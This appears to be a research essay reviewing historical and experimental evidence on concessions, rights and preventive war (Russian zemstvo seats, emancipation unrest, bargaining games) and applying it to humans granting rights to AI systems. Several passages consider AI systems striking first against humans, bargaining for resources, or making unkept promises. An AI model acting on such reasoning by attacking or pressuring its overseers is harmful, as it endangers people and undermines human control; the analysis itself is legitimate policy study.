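The franchise model's most distinctive prediction is that a group that can often threaten its rulers will get fewer rights than one that rarely can. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) tests this on the Russian Empire. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created the zemstvo, an elected local assembly that could levy taxes and spend the money on schools, healthcare and other services. The law set how many seats in each district went to rural landowners, urban property owners and peasant communes. Across 365 districts, the peasants' share ranged from 15 to 69 per cent and averaged 41.

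Dower and colleagues first adapt the model so that the elite can hand over any share of control, instead of all or none. With the numbers used earlier for a transitory threat, the smallest share that prevents a revolt equals the floor needed in quiet periods.

They measure a district's unrest as the share of years from 1851 to 1863 in which a Soviet-era chronicle records a disturbance there. A simple comparison that controls for population, soil and distance from Moscow finds only a small effect. Three more years of unrest out of the thirteen are associated with a loss of about one percentage point of seats.

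Dower and colleagues think this figure is too low. The chronicle almost certainly missed many disturbances and may have included some that worried nobody, and such errors tend to make a real relationship look weaker than it is. The researchers therefore use instrumental variables, a method that relies only on the variation in unrest explained by an outside factor. They try two such factors, the proportion of serfs in the district in 1858 and the degree of religious division.

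| Method | Loss of peasant seats from three more years of unrest (percentage points) | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Using serfdom | 9.8 | 6.0 to 13.6 |
| Using religious division | 7.6 | −0.2 to 15.3 |

The estimate based on serfdom is large. It implies that the peasant share of seats in an otherwise typical district would fall from 48.3 per cent, nearly a majority, to 38.5 per cent.

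The instrumental estimate is also ten times the simple one, which is a reason for caution. In *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science*, Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) re-ran 70 instrumental variable analyses from three leading journals. The instrumental estimate was larger than the simple one in 68 of them, and at least five times larger in 24. They suspect that the outside factor often affects the outcome other than through the supposed cause. The resulting bias is worse when the factor is only weakly related to that cause.

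Serfdom is strongly related to unrest, so the remaining concern is that it affected the allocation of seats in other ways. Seats depended partly on property, and nobles may have had more land or influence in districts where they had owned more serfs. Dower and colleagues control for the size of peasants' land allotments and the number of rural schools, and the result remains. They attribute the gap to errors in the chronicle, but if those errors were purely random, about nine tenths of the variation in recorded unrest would have to be noise. They point out that the errors may not have been random, in which case no simple calculation applies.

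The estimate based on religious division is similar, which is somewhat reassuring because religious division is almost unrelated to serfdom after controls. But that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero. The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size.

### The payments that should have followed

In the franchise model, a group that poses a frequent threat gets fewer rights because it can rely on payments instead. Dower and colleagues look for evidence of those payments in the number of rural schools opened between 1860 and 1880. Such schools were a common way to spend public money on the poor.

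Some districts had no zemstvo, so peasants there had no assembly seats from which to demand schools. Any extra spending on schools would have had to come from the authorities' fear of the peasants, so more unrest should have led to more schools. The link between unrest and schools should be weaker in districts with a zemstvo, because restless peasants frightened the authorities more but also had fewer seats.

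The data show the opposite. Across 488 districts, those with more unrest tended to have fewer schools, and this relationship was stronger in the 123 districts without a zemstvo. The comparison is imperfect because the districts without a zemstvo were mostly in the borderlands, where Polish nobles or military governors often held power. Schools were also only one kind of public spending, although the result holds after a rough adjustment for the others. Still, there is little sign here that rulers bought off the peasants they feared most.

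Dower and colleagues consider three other reasons why restless peasants might have received fewer seats, including punishment and cost. They find punishment less convincing because a government that wanted to look tough would hardly have created local assemblies, and because the peasants' share then stayed fixed until 1890, when it fell. Cost could matter because the central state paid for the troops who put down revolts, so it may have given local nobles more control in troubled districts to encourage them to keep order themselves.

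They find punishment a less plausible explanation than officials' fear that seats in the assemblies would "fan the flames" by giving rebellious peasants access to the machinery of the state. Paine models this threat-enhancing effect. One historian they cite says the interior minister, Petr Valuev, wanted to keep "communists and men of low morality" out of the assemblies.

These explanations have different implications for AI systems. If frequent threats make promises of payment believable, humans can safely withhold lasting rights from systems that remain dangerous. If rulers withhold rights because they fear strengthening a dangerous group, the group may get neither rights nor reliable payments. The number of seats would look the same in both cases, but the group would have a reason to stay quiet only in the first.

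### A concession that was followed by more unrest

The fear that concessions would increase unrest had a recent basis. In 1856, after Russia's defeat in the Crimean War, Alexander II declared that it was better to end serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below. He freed the serfs in 1861. Earlier work by Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, which Dower and colleagues summarise, found that disturbances among former serfs rose sharply after emancipation. Disturbances among peasants who had never been serfs fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance.

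A bad harvest or a general mood of revolt probably does not explain the rise, since either would have affected both groups. Better record-keeping might explain part of it. The government sent officials to settle disputes between landowners and former serfs, and these officials may have reported incidents that would previously have gone unnoticed.

The peasants' grievance was mainly about land. The reform gave them legal freedom at once but much less land than they had expected, and it left the division of the estates largely to local nobles, who arranged it in their own favour. The franchise model leaves out this problem, because in it no member of the elite controls whether people receive the benefits of a right they have been granted.

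AI property rights could easily run into the same problem. Suppose a law let AI systems keep a share of their earnings but left each developer to decide what counted as earnings. A system that had expected to control real resources might find that it had gained almost nothing, even though the law had confirmed that it was entitled to more. Humans' early concession would then have failed to secure peace.

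Alexander acted before a general uprising, but Denmark's king waited until March 1848, when revolution was spreading across Central Europe and a restless crowd had gathered outside his palace. Two cases can't show whether early concessions work better than late ones. But Aidt and Jensen's data suggest that the Danish pattern was common, since reform became much more likely when alarming news arrived from abroad. This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal that humans grant rights to AI systems while those systems still give them little cause for alarm.

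### Rising powers in the historical record

The best-known statistic on rising powers comes from the political scientist Graham Allison. He examined 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 ended in war.

Allison's count is weaker evidence than it sounds. It includes only rivalries important enough to attract his attention, so it doesn't give the chance of war in an ordinary shift of power. It also doesn't show how often similar states went to war when their relative power was stable. And some of the wars may have started for reasons other than the declining side's wish to stop its rival's rise. Allison doesn't think that war between the United States and China is inevitable.

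The First World War shows that it can be hard to classify a party as rising or declining. Germany was rising relative to Britain but declining relative to Russia. Its strategists feared Russia's growth and considered attacking before Russia became too strong. An AI model may likewise be rising relative to humans and declining relative to its own successors.

Leaders also respond differently to the same logic. Otto von Bismarck once held that a government which thought war inevitable would be foolish to let the enemy choose the moment, but he later compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

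How much leaders care about the future is especially difficult to study with historical data, because researchers cannot observe a leader's discount factor. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) gives this as a main reason for studying the question in the laboratory.

### Does a longer future make peace easier?

In many situations it does, and Salib and Goldstein's case for trade depends on this.

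Fearon's model of preventive war predicts the reverse. If the future hardly matters, a declining party can take a good deal now and ignore what happens later. If it matters a great deal, so does the bad bargain that is coming. In the earlier example, the excluded party's chance of winning was about to jump from 0.2 to 0.8. The incumbent's choice depends on the discount factor, which can also stand for the chance that there will be another period:

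| Discount factor | Incumbent's value of attacking | Incumbent's value of peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The incumbent prefers peace as long as the discount factor is below about 0.43.

Tingley tested this with pairs of players who divided a prize over several rounds. If one player rejected the other's offer, both paid a cost and a lottery gave the whole prize to one of them. The players knew that their chances in the lottery would change, and Tingley varied the probability that the game would continue. When the game was more likely to continue, bargaining broke down more often, especially once the players had some experience.

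The effect grew stronger with practice, which suggests that the players had come to understand the incentives. If they had been fighting out of confusion, practice should have reduced the effect. In a separate experiment based on a different model, McBride and Skaperdas also found that a longer future led to more conflict.

People who care about their grandchildren have the most to gain from stopping AI systems now if they expect those systems to overtake humanity. The result goes against the common intuition that these people are the most likely to seek a lasting peace with AI.

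### What makes people less likely to fight

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) uses a shorter game. A rising player and a declining player divide a prize worth 1 in each of two stages. The rising player makes the offers, and the declining player can accept or fight. The winner of a fight gets the entire 2, and both players pay a cost for fighting. The declining player is more likely than the rising player to win a fight in the first stage, but less likely in the second.

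Suppose the declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a fight costs 0.2. Fighting then is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. Peace is worth at most 1, because even if the rising player hands over the whole of the first prize, it will be strong enough to keep all of the second. The theory therefore predicts a fight in every such game. If fighting cost 0.7, it would be worth only 0.9, and a first offer of 0.9 would keep the peace.

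The theory predicts war every time under one set of rules and never under the other. Participants did fight less often when the shift in power was small enough for peace to be possible in theory, and when the rising player could bind itself to its second offer, but the differences were far smaller than predicted.

The cost of fighting had the clearest effect on preventive wars. They became more common when it was low and almost disappeared when it was very high, provided the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage. This supports Salib and Goldstein's suggestion that humans should keep the ability to impose heavy losses on an attacker, and it suggests that AI systems would be safer if attacking them also brought heavy losses. In this game the rising player has to be generous while it is weak, whereas in the concession model it would receive concessions at that stage.

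Two other experiments support the same conclusion. Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017) measured players' skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, as their bargaining power changed. They too found that people reject offers when they expect the other side to become stronger. *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) tested the idea that people will agree on efficient policies regardless of who holds power, provided that bargaining has no transaction costs. The results largely support the theory that commitment problems hinder such agreements.

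### Talk, trust and repeated dealings

Abbink and colleagues found fewer wars when players could send each other messages before the game, although in theory a promise that nobody can enforce shouldn't stop a preventive war. Other experiments they review had mixed results. In one, side payments reduced conflict only when they were binding. In another, letting players agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin sometimes reduced conflict, even though either player could ignore the result.

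People may keep such promises because they dislike breaking their word, or because they expect others to dislike it. Whether an AI system would do the same depends on its training, and a developer could train a system to talk persuasively about promises without making it more likely to keep them. People who relied on habits formed with other people could badly misjudge such a system.

Abbink and colleagues also found fewer wars when the same two people played the game together repeatedly. This is compatible with Tingley's result because the two experiments repeat different things. In Tingley's game, a longer future means living longer with the new balance of power. Abbink and colleagues restarted the whole game, so a player who had lost a war started the next round with their original odds. A rising player who broke their word could expect punishment, because they would soon need the other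 player's trust again.

A war between humans and AI systems might be their last dealing with each other. If the winner could permanently disable the loser, a reputation for keeping promises would be useless afterwards. Repeated dealings are more relevant to smaller disputes, such as whether a developer pays a system what it offered for reporting a security hole, because each side could lose something and still bargain again.

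Only the declining player can start a fight in the game, which lets Abbink and colleagues study the fear of a bad future bargain without the fear of an imminent attack. But Goldstein thinks AI systems might strike first because they expect humans to do so. A low rate of conflict in this game would therefore understate the risk of conflict when both sides could attack.

### Copies, replacements and fast growth

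The evidence is strongest for the predictions that people facing a large, expected loss of bargaining power are more likely to fight, and that rulers are more likely to extend rights when revolution seems close. The prediction that frequent threats lead to fewer rights has some support, but evidence from the Russian schools counts against the idea that reliable payments replace rights, which much of the case for delay depends on.

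The laboratory findings are more useful for predicting the behavior of humans than of AI systems, because the players were people and the one who decided whether to fight was on the declining side, where humans would be. AI systems would be on the other side, and their behavior there could depend partly on features that no peasantry or rising state had.

Dower and colleagues assume that past unrest is a reasonable guide to future unrest, partly because people who have rebelled once learn how to organise. Russian officials could use years of disturbances to judge which districts were dangerous. A developer might have no such record for a new model, because thousands of copies could have the same skills on their first day. A long period without incidents from an earlier model would be weak evidence about the new one.

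A larger difference is that AI systems can be replaced. The tsar could free the peasants, shoot at them or deny them seats, but he couldn't exchange them for peasants with different aims. None of these experiments replaced the rising player halfway through with a newcomer who had different interests. The player who made an offer in the first stage was the same one who could go back on it in the second, whereas an AI system that makes an offer may have been replaced by a different model by then.

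Speed makes both problems worse. The rises that led to the First World War took decades, and the laboratory players knew in advance how far the odds would shift. Humans may have to respond to a much faster change whose size they don't know. The law that set the peasants' share of seats in 1864 stayed in force for 26 years. If developers retired every model as quickly as Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, about fourteen successive models would come and go in that time.
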